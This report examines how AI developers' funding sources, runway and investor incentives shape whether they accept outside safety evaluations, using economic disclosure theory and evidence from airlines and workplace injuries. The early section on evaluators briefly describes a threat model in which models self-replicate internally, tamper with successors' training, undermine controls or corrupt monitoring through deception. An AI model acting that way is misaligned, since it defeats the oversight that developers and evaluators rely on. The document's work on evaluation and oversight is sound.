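# How Financing Affects AI Developers' Willingness to Accept Outside Evaluation

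## What is outside evaluation, and how are AI developers financed?

Outside evaluation is the testing or review of a product, or of its maker's safety practices, by people the maker does not employ. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest level of capability. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed its trials, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to give outside testers access, how early to do so, and what the testers may publish.

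Many of these companies also spend very large sums well before they earn them, so they depend on investors and lenders who can stop funding them. An investor in a hurry might push a developer to skip a month of testing, while a cautious lender might refuse to lend to a developer that no outsider has examined. Whether either pressure changes which outside evaluations developers accept is an empirical question, and discussing it requires some terms from testing and finance.

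### What evaluators examine

Outside evaluators most often test a finished model. Around the time of release, they send it requests and record whether it can, for example, write working code for breaking into computers or guide a novice through a step in growing a pathogen. A finished model is the easiest thing for a developer to hand over, but testing it leaves a good deal out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that developers' staff often use a model long before the public does, and that some of the worst risks may arise then. A model with the wrong goals might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

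Catching that requires examining models during training and internal use, so evaluators have begun asking to work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works there with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a step in this direction, in which six people spent four months within OpenAI and examined, among other things, whether training itself rewards a model for undermining its controls.

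Evaluators can also examine the company, including whether its monitoring tools cover every place where the model runs and what staff do when a model behaves alarmingly. Even if a model passes every test, poor security could let thieves copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to judge the whole organization from one component.

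The same paper defines three terms that are easy to confuse. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as that a training run used a stated amount of computing power. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. For example, a tester evaluates a model by measuring how often it helps with cyberattacks, and verifies a claim by checking the logs to confirm that the company ran its own cyberattack test before launch. An auditor may do both before signing a conclusion.

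That signed conclusion is the part that buyers and investors can use. Outside evaluation that ends in a conclusion others can rely on is called third-party assurance, and plenty of outside work doesn't produce one. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of practice among its member companies, includes work in which outsiders check the developer's tests or apply their own methods, and also work in which they only supply expertise the developer lacks. A virologist who helps a developer design an in-house test may do a lot of good, but her help doesn't give customers a conclusion they can rely on.

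### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
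| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; safety documents; incident records; interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; safety-related internal messages; any decision the auditor wants to examine | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
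| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The main step on this scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a company's deliberate deception, which auditors start to look for at AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist novel cyberattacks, a useful but quite narrow finding. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties have almost no trust in each other, such as two rival governments checking that each other's companies keep to an agreement.

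The paper, published in January 2026, described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets, and described AAL-4 as infeasible with existing technology. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

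The cost figures are admittedly loose guesses, but even if they are several times too low, the fee is small for a company that spends billions on computing power. A developer mostly gives up time and control, and it can do so a little at a time.

### Degrees of acceptance

When a developer announces an outside evaluation, the amount of scrutiny it has accepted can vary widely. That amount depends on when the evaluation happens, how much access the evaluator gets, who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may publish, and whether the findings affect the decision to release.

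*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of testing periods, from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. With a few days, testers can run tests they have already built. With several weeks, they can design tests for the particular model, fix bugs in their own setup and run everything again. Testers who get only the public product are in the worst position, because safety filters hide what the model could do without them, query limits can leave the results statistically weak, and any alarming capability they find is already available to users. For the developer, a long evaluation can conflict with the release schedule.

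Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model to evaluators, including the ability to train it further. A developer can grant extensive access to its model and still withhold its own test results and documents about training.

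Researchers also define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues classify seeing the model's written reasoning as gray-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues say that black-box access sometimes includes it. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement of "gray-box access" unless someone lists what the testers saw.

Developers have some reasonable grounds for limiting outside evaluators' access. An outsider can work out features of a model's design from its output probabilities, and an evaluator who serves several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar safeguards can probably address most of these risks.

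A developer that chooses its own evaluator can avoid harsh ones, and Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for each frontier developer to embed several evaluation organizations, none of which it owns, governs or does other significant business with. Even then, the developer may vet individual evaluators. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the people whom Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to work on OpenAI's premises need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable but still gives it a veto over who does the evaluation.

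Publication terms vary just as widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from contracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and kept the contract terms confidential. Transluce has looser terms. It keeps editorial control, but OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information (a redaction right) and bars publication of any results about models it uses only internally. Transluce may also disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers can give the published results less weight if they did.

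Delaying publication is a milder form of control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. The delay is clearly sensible for a security hole, but less helpful to a customer who has to decide this month.

Evaluations differ in how much they affect the release decision. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions, but a company can be informed of problems and still release the model. Under the strongest arrangement, the developer would need the evaluator's consent to release. The terms Transluce lists do not include this power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.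 An evaluation's influence on release is the hardest dimension for outsiders to observe, since a developer can delay or change a release for many reasons and need not disclose which one mattered.

Developers can be open in one respect and closed in another, so there is little reason to expect financing to affect all five in the same way. A company about to run out of cash would probably worry most about delay, while one with years of funding and a close rival may worry far more about disclosure.

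### Where the money comes from

Young technology companies usually start with venture equity, which means selling shares to investment funds that hope to resell them later for much more. The money tends to come in rounds that each depend on progress since the last, an arrangement called staged financing. Investors can refuse to fund a new round, and can sometimes withhold part of a current one if the company misses a milestone on which payment depends. Their power is greatest shortly before the company runs out of cash. Once they have paid, they generally can't take their money back, but they often hold board seats and can veto major steps such as selling the company.

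Venture investors' shares commonly carry a liquidation preference, which entitles them to be paid before founders and employees if the company is sold or closes down. Suppose investors pay $100 million for a quarter of a company, with the right to choose between getting that $100 million back first and taking a quarter of the proceeds. If the company sells for $120 million, they take $100 million and everyone else shares $20 million. If it sells for $1 billion, they take their quarter, $250 million. The preference determines who receives less in a disappointing sale, but it does not let anyone cut off funding while the company is operating. If the company needs rescuing, new investors may demand to be paid before the old ones as a condition of investing.

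A strategic investor is a company that invests partly for business reasons, such as selling the developer computing power. It can decline to join the next funding round or withhold an installment if the developer has not met its conditions. It may also control something the developer needs every day, so renewing a supply contract can matter as much as a funding round.

Lenders want interest and repayment on a fixed date, and they get no share of the gains if the borrower does extremely well. They can refuse to lend at the outset or to replace the loan when it falls due. Before then, they usually have some protection from covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement such as keeping a minimum amount of cash. If the borrower breaks one, the lender may demand early repayment. Lenders therefore have a reason to care about disasters, but mainly those that would stop repayment.

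Some AI developers belong to a larger company and are funded by its profits, as Google DeepMind is within Alphabet. The parent company's executives set the developer's budget and can cut it at any time, without outside investors having any say. They can also wait for returns for as long as the main business earns enough.

A stock market listing raises money when the company sells new shares to the public, and investors can decline to buy in that sale or any later one. Shareholders who lose faith in the company can sell their shares to other investors, but the company keeps the money it raised. A falling share price still hurts the company, because new shares raise less money and employees' stock is worth less. Listed companies must also publish accounts checked by an outside auditor, but this requirement does not cover safety tests of their products.

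Two numbers measure how exposed a company is to these people. Its burn rate is the cash it spends each month beyond what it takes in, and its runway is the number of months it can last at that rate without new money. A developer with $600 million in the bank that spends $80 million a month and takes in $30 million has a burn rate of $50 million a month and a runway of 12 months. If a release waits three weeks for outside testers, the wait uses up about 6 percent of that runway. If the burn rate doubles, the runway falls to six months, and the same wait uses up about 12 percent of it. In practice, the pressure starts earlier than these figures suggest, because raising a round can take months and investors will want to see progress first.

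A company's legal form also matters, though less directly. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, which are ordinary profit-making companies with an added public purpose in their founding charter. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives directors legal protection if they accept a costly evaluation that shareholders dislike, but it does not require them to accept one. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and it can choose whether to have an outsider check the report. Only shareholders with a large enough stake (generally 2 percent, or shares worth $2 million in a listed company if that is less)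 can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The legal form also brings in no money, so a public benefit corporation with six months of cash left must still persuade the same investors as any other company.

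## When does it pay a firm to be tested by outsiders?

A company that needs money may gain from outside evaluation, because investors who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will offer both the same price. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly in used cars, insurance and company accounts. Their models set out fairly exact, hard-to-meet conditions under which a firm will volunteer for testing.

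### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether their car is bad (a "lemon") and buyers don't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the cars left for sale are worse than average. Buyers realize this and offer less, which drives out the next-best cars too.

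In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. At any lower price, the average quality on offer is still half the price, and buyers value it at only three-quarters of the price, so no cars are sold.

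A careful AI developer that sells shares alongside careless ones has a milder form of the same problem. It pays for its own caution, but much of the benefit goes to the reputation of AI developers in general. Akerlof listed some institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. Outside evaluation could work similarly if good firms choose to undergo it.

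### Why silence can count against a firm

A seller who can prove quality at no cost and can't lie, perhaps because buyers can check afterward and get their money back, does best to disclose the true quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples, where only the seller knows the number. If the label gives no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, a buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, where one would most expect concealment.

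The same reasoning applies to companies. If developers' true values range evenly from zero to $10 billion and investors can't tell them apart, investors pay $5 billion for each. Developers worth more than $5 billion then prove their value. The rest are worth $2.5 billion on average, so those worth more than that prove it too, and the average of the remainder falls to $1.25 billion. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a worthless developer has no reason to prove its value.

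Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, he assumes it is unfavorable, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom also studied buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A developer that ran forty safety tests and published the ten best results would be acting much like this salesman.

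Some AI developers give outsiders months of access, while others give them none before release. If unravelling worked fully, every developer except the worst would ask for thorough evaluations, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in AI.

### What stops the unravelling

Proof usually costs something. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, firms disclose only news above a threshold, and that a higher cost raises the threshold (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). Suppose each of the developers described above must pay $1 billion for proof. Those worth more than $2 billion will pay. The others stay silent, and investors value them at their average, $1 billion. A developer worth $1.5 billion would have only $0.5 billion left after proving its worth, so it does better by staying silent and being valued at $1 billion. If proof costs $2.5 billion, half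 of the developers stay silent, and at $5 billion they all do.

Because testing is so burdensome, a developer's silence is weak evidence of a bad product. A decent developer may have declined the test because of lost time and exposed secrets, more than because of fees. Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the firm more. Better tests might therefore attract more volunteers, though they also tend to take longer.

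Investors may also be unsure whether a firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. If some managers have no forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Suppose that only half of the developers in the example have a test result, and that publishing it is free. Those whose results show a value above about $4.1 billion will publish, and investors will value each silent developer at about $4.1 billion, including some that know they are worthless. If four-fifths of developers have a result, the cutoff falls to about $3.1 billion. Dye found the same tendency in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, where a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether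 it has received information.

When an AI evaluation is confidential, outsiders can't distinguish a developer with an alarming result from one that nobody has tested. A developer could remove this ambiguity by announcing each evaluation before the results arrive. Information from other sources may also encourage disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) found that public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that it replaces their own disclosures.

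Many of the models include only one piece of news. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that managers deciding whether to disclose something today must also consider what they may learn later. A developer that publishes a good evaluation of one AI model will probably face questions if it publishes nothing about the next, so it has a reason to hesitate before publishing the first.

Firms also need someone else to supply the proof. Asseyer and Weksler describe how sellers get verifiable information from certifiers, who judge a product against a standard. Certifiers have their own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may do best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

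Firms may pay for a certificate even if it gives investors no information. Suppose that the only certifier approves every developer that pays, and that investors treat a developer without a certificate as worthless. Investors will pay $5 billion for a certified developer, the average value of the whole group, so every developer will pay up to $5 billion for the certificate. If the certifier instead reported exact values for a single fixed fee, it would earn the most by charging $2.5 billion. Only the more valuable half of the developers would buy, so it would earn an average of $1.25 billion per developer in the group, a quarter of what it could earn by approving every developer that pays.

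That case is extreme, and Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that if firms can improve their products, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to do so. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that a certifier then raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

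Real certificates are often coarse. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which issues pass/fail labels for products and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. A developer might well prefer this kind of label, especially if it chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Accepting monitoring to get cheaper capital

Grossman's seller proves what is already in the box, but investors in a company also worry about what its managers will do after they have the money. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) analyzed an owner-manager who sells part of her company to outsiders. If she keeps 60 percent and spends $10 million of the company's money on a private jet, she bears only $6 million of the cost. Investors expect this kind of spending and pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling showed that if investors predict it correctly, the original owner bears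 the whole fall in the company's value.

She therefore has a reason to let investors check on her. Their right to do so raises the share price, and she keeps the increase minus the cost of the checking. She bears that cost even if the investors pay the auditor, because they then offer that much less for the shares.

Borrowing creates a similar problem. After a company borrows for a safe project, its owners may be tempted to switch to a riskier one, because they keep the gains if it succeeds while the lender bears much of the loss if it fails. Lenders who foresee this will lend less against the same promise of repayment, or demand covenants. The company can often prepare detailed accounts more cheaply than its lenders could, so a manager can benefit from agreeing in advance to provide them and have an independent auditor vouch for them. Jensen and Meckling used this argument to explain why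 firms would hire auditors voluntarily.

An embedded evaluator who watches how a developer trains its models could serve the same purpose. The developer has to commit to this supervision before it receives investors' money, because an owner who has already been paid has less reason to accept it. Staged financing helps because the developer must persuade investors again at each round.

Investors will pay only for monitoring that protects them. They want to know whether managers are wasting money, and some would consider a two-month safety review a waste. A lender has more reason to want a check on risky releases than a shareholder who hopes for a tenfold return, because the lender gains nothing extra from a spectacular success.

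### A decision rule

Suppose that safe developers are worth $10 billion each and unsafe ones $4 billion. Investors think that 60 percent are safe but can't tell which, so they value an untested developer at 0.6 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $4 billion = $7.6 billion. Owners who are about to sell a safe developer would therefore gain $2.4 billion by proving that it is safe.

Suppose the developer also expects a winner-take-all market, in which the first or best firm captures most of the profits. If the winner gets a further $50 billion, and waiting for the test cuts the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, the delay costs 0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion. The developer would lose $0.1 billion overall by taking the test, so it refuses, even though it would pass and the fee is trivial.

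More generally, a developer that cares only about its own value should accept an outside evaluation when

**K + B > F + D + H**

K is the value of cheaper capital, and B is any other benefit, such as gaining new customers or finding flaws in time to fix them. F is the cost of the fee and staff time, D is the cost of delay, and H is the expected harm from a bad or leaked finding. In the example, K is $2.4 billion, D is $2.5 billion, and the other terms are zero.

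K depends partly on what other developers do. The $7.6 billion valuation assumes that no safe developer has proved itself. Each one that does leaves the untested group less safe on average. Once more than about one in fifteen of the safe developers have taken the test, investors value an untested developer at less than $7.5 billion, and testing pays for the remaining safe ones. If all the safe developers take it, investors value an untested one at only $4 billion, and a safe one gains $6 billion from proof. The same companies with the same costs could therefore settle into either testing or refusing, and a few early volunteers could determine which happens.

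### Which terms financing changes

Owners get the full $2.4 billion only if they sell the whole company. Suppose instead that a safe developer raises $1 billion by issuing new shares while investors value it at $7.6 billion. The new investors get 1/8.6 of the company, or 11.6 percent. With the new cash the company is really worth $11 billion, so the developer has given up $1.28 billion of stock for $1 billion. Proving its safety first would have saved it $0.28 billion. If it raises $5 billion, proof saves about $0.95 billion, and testing is worthwhile only if the delay reduces its chance at the prize by less than 1.9 percentage points.

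K is therefore largest for developers that need a lot of outside money, and close to zero for one funded by a parent company's profits. Needing cash can thus give a firm more reason to accept testing. A stock market listing can also raise K, though not always. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* describes how companies going public can use disclosure to reassure buyers who fear that better-informed investors will take the best shares, but also how strategically withholding information can sometimes bring a higher expected price.

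The need for money also raises D. A three-week test may cause a developer that is short of cash to miss a milestone and lose an installment of funding, while a developer with years of cash mostly loses time. This gives firms short of cash an incentive to cut testing, though whether they do is an empirical question. D also grows with the payoff investors expect, and a strategic investor that wants the product for its own customers can add a deadline.

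H depends heavily on timing. Say there is a 10 percent chance of a bad finding. If it arrives just before a funding round and costs the developer $4 billion in value, H is $0.4 billion. If the developer has plenty of cash and can quietly fix the problem for $0.5 billion, H is $0.05 billion. A redaction right can lower H further, but it also lowers K if investors suspect the developer of using it to hide bad news.

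A developer that depends on investors gains more from a good test result, but delays and bad results are also more dangerous to it. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger. A developer that has just closed a large funding round and expects to raise another in two years may be in the best position to accept a test, because it can withstand the delay and a good result could raise its share price in the next round.

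### Where the theory fits AI badly

The models mostly assume that a firm knows how good its product is, but AI developers often don't know how good theirs is. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks of their own systems, and that commercial pressures can make failure "unthinkable or at least unspeakable" inside a company. This greatly changes the calculation in the example. If the developer knows no more than investors do, a test gives it a 60 percent chance of gaining $2.4 billion and a 40 percent chance of losing $3.6 billion, so its average gain is zero.

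Such a developer's only reason to test is B. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers addressed before release. If fixing an unsafe model costs $1 billion and investors trust the repair, the developer's expected value is $9.6 billion with the test and $7.6 billion without it. The $2 billion gain comes from improving the product, so it disappears if the test happens too late for repairs.

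Safety is also much harder to prove than a number of apples. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is hard to verify because "best" is so vague. He adds that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask about. A company buying an AI model has much the same problem. Where proof is too expensive, Grossman's alternative is a full warranty, under which the seller pays if the product fails, so the buyer no longer needs to know its quality. A developer could offer one against ordinary failures, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. A warranty against a catastrophe would be nearly worthless, since the developer couldn't pay.

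The most serious gap is that the $6 billion difference in value between safe and unsafe developers leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor investors. Suppose an unsafe model also has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to these people. The expected damage is $10 billion, two and a half times what an unsafe developer in the example is worth without the prize. Even if courts make the developer pay everything it has, a $4 billion company faces an expected bill of only $40 million. Perfectly informed investors would take the $40 million into account and could ignore the rest. Unravelling doesn't fix this, because investors already know about the remaining damage and have no financial reason to act on it.

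A developer's cost of delay, by contrast, can overstate the cost to society. When delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize by five percentage points, most of that chance presumably passes to rivals. The developer loses $2.5 billion, but society may lose very little. A test that is clearly worthwhile for the public can therefore seem unprofitable to every developer.

Some of the benefits of testing go to outsiders too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that risks in one foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) often carry over to others, so finding a flaw in one company's model may help its competitors protect their users. It also notes that developers often differ in background and location from the people AI harms most, while third-party evaluators are more varied. Neither benefit does much for the tested company's share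 price.

Grossman concluded that governments don't need to force firms to disclose when proof is free, but he urged "extreme caution" about extending this conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly and affects others. Akerlof thought that where private and social returns differ, government intervention can sometimes leave everyone better off. He wrote that private institutions may also address the problem, but they tend to be large and can concentrate power in harmful ways.

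## Does shortage of cash make firms cut safety and testing?

A company that is short of cash might turn outside testers away because it can't afford to wait for them. Its owners might also have so little left to lose that they would rather risk releasing an untested product. The best evidence on whether firms behave like this comes from older industries, where economists have compared companies' finances with their accidents, workplace injuries and product recalls.

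### The cost of waiting

A developer that burns $100 million a month and has $600 million in the bank has six months of runway. Delaying a release by two months for outside testing would use up a third of it. For a developer with the same burn rate and $6 billion, the same delay would use up a thirtieth. Either developer would go through $200 million during the delay, but only the poorer one would have to worry about surviving it.

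If the poorer developer's next funding round takes four months and can't start until the product is out, the test uses up all the developer's spare time. If the developer then had to spend three weeks fixing a flaw, it would run out of money before the new investors paid.

Outside testing delays a launch less if testers can work while the developer's own staff are still finishing the model. A company short of cash therefore has some reason to prefer an embedded evaluator to a long test between completion and launch.

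A firm that needs its cash this year may drop a safety project even if the project is worth more than it costs. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety work pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, and that serious accidents are so rare that the benefit is hard to demonstrate to investors.

### Gambling with investors' money

Suppose investors have a claim on the first $1 billion of a developer's value and the founders own the rest. If the developer tests its model before releasing it, the company will certainly be worth $1 billion. If it releases the model untested, the company has a 20 percent chance of being worth $4 billion and an 80 percent chance of being worth nothing.

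| | Release after testing | Release untested, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $1 billion | 0.2 × $1 billion = $0.2 billion |
| Founders | nothing | 0.2 × $3 billion = $0.6 billion |
| Total | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |

Skipping the test destroys $0.2 billion of value, but the founders still gain $0.6 billion because the investors bear the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting, the conflict between owners and lenders that Jensen and Meckling described. Start-ups that keep developing weak drug candidates may be making a similar calculation.

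The founders' temptation to skip the test comes more from the company's low value than from a shortage of cash. If the tested developer were worth $3 billion, the founders would get $2 billion by testing and would not want to gamble. In this example, they prefer the test whenever it leaves the company worth more than $1.6 billion. A developer with enough cash to last for years could still face the problem if its value had fallen close to what its investors can claim.

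Investors know about this and try to protect themselves. In *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (2002), Kaplan and Strömberg examined 67 investments by 11 venture capital firms and found that investors had more control when risk was greater. Investors with enough control would block the untested release in the example, since it costs them $0.8 billion on average.

The investors might not block a bigger gamble. Suppose they can swap their preference for half of the company. With a $4 billion prize, they would get $2 billion if the gamble succeeded, or $0.4 billion on average, and would still want the test. With a $15 billion prize, they would average $1.5 billion from the untested release and would side with the founders. Roth, a finance researcher at Stanford, describes venture capital as a business with a high risk of failure and a small chance of extreme returns. A fund that holds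 dozens of companies can tolerate four out of five such gambles failing. It has no reason to like a gamble that loses money on average, but it may accept one that earns a lot on average and harms people outside the company, since the fund doesn't bear their losses.

Founders can even be the cautious ones. Davis, Morse and Wang (2018), in *The Leveraging of Silicon Valley*, model a founder who values the company's survival for its own sake and a venture capitalist who cares only about the money. To see how they come to disagree, imagine a company that must raise one more round of $1 billion:

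- If things go fairly well, the company will be worth $1.5 billion, which leaves $0.5 billion for the existing owners after the new investors take shares worth what they paid.
- If things go very well, it will be worth $2.5 billion, which leaves the existing owners $1.5 billion.
- If things go badly, it will be worth $0.5 billion, nobody will put in $1 billion, and it will close.

A riskier strategy makes the middle outcome 20 percentage points less likely and each of the others 10 points more likely. The owners gain 0.1 × $1.5 billion = $150 million from the higher chance of a triumph and lose 0.2 × $0.5 billion = $100 million from the lower chance of the middle outcome. They are $50 million better off on average, although the company is more likely to close.

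For a founder who would pay $60 million to keep the company alive, that added danger is equivalent to losing $6 million. Her share of the gain is also $6 million if she owns 12 percent of the company, so she prefers the risky strategy to the cautious one only if she owns more than that. The venture capitalist always prefers the risky strategy, which gives him a reason to keep her stake from falling below 12 percent.

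A company can make its cash last longer and delay selling shares by taking on venture debt, a short loan it expects to repay from its next funding round. If it meets its milestone in the meantime, it can sell the shares at a better price. Davis and colleagues found that an extra $125,000 of this debt in early financing was associated with a 6 percent higher likelihood of closing within three years, and with a 7 to 10 percent higher likelihood that surviving companies would find a buyer. This is consistent with debt encouraging companies to gamble. But early-stage companies with low valuations, often a sign of a missed target, were also more likely to borrow, so some of those closures would probably have happened anyway.

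### What staged financing rewards

*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examines a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. The investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding projects with little chance of going public. They checked on companies more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders find it hardest to judge how a company is doing.

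The need to raise money affects what a company does in the months before a funding round. Suppose a developer has a free month and can either get its coding agent to finish a task the previous version couldn't, or invite outsiders to test whether the agent sometimes deletes customers' files. The improved agent would make a good demonstration for investors. If the test goes well, investors learn only that there is no bad news, and if it goes badly, they may decide not to invest.

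Staged financing could instead encourage outside testing if investors made a completed test one of the milestones, because a developer that refused would lose its next round of funding. But the investors Gompers studied were judging a company's chance of going public, and such investors would demand a safety test only if they thought failing or skipping it would hurt that chance.

### Airline profits and accidents

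Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) of 35 large American passenger airlines with their accidents in the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. She controlled for differences such as flight length, experience and foreign routes. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of 1981–86, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

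The estimate is rather imprecise, and on its own it could just about be due to chance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. Stable differences in management can't explain why the same airline had more accidents after less profitable years. They could explain a link between profits and safety across different airlines, even if money had no effect, because some managers may be good at both.

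The effect seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. The accident figures were too noisy to confirm this difference, but reports of less serious incidents at 26 airlines supported it. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely. If closer watching is the reason, outside supervision can weaken the link between a firm's finances and its safety. In that case, an AI developer that decides for itself how much supervision to accept is more like the smaller airlines, which are watched less closely.

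Brigham Young University reported on a study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were least likely when an airline's results were much better or much worse than in its recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from the profit goal went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. The risk may therefore be highest near the target, where a small saving on maintenance could decide whether managers reach it. Similarly, a start-up close to its next funding milestone might skimp more on safety and testing than one that has already missed it badly.

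### Debt, injuries and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw studied a much larger sample of 2,251 listed American firms from 2002 to 2009, with injury data for individual workplaces. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, about 22 percentage points, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 6.5 percent. Injuries were associated with past debt but not future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

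Heavily indebted firms may differ from others in ways that nobody has recorded, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the United States briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits, relative to similar firms that didn't.
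- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- When oil prices rose, injuries fell at the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. This estimate is partly extrapolation, because the tax holiday and the credit crisis were only about a third that large and changed injuries by 2 to 3 percent. Each event also has weaknesses as an experiment. The oil result depends on 19 companies, and injuries at the firms hit by the credit crisis were already following a different trend. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would produce the same pattern in all three.

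An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

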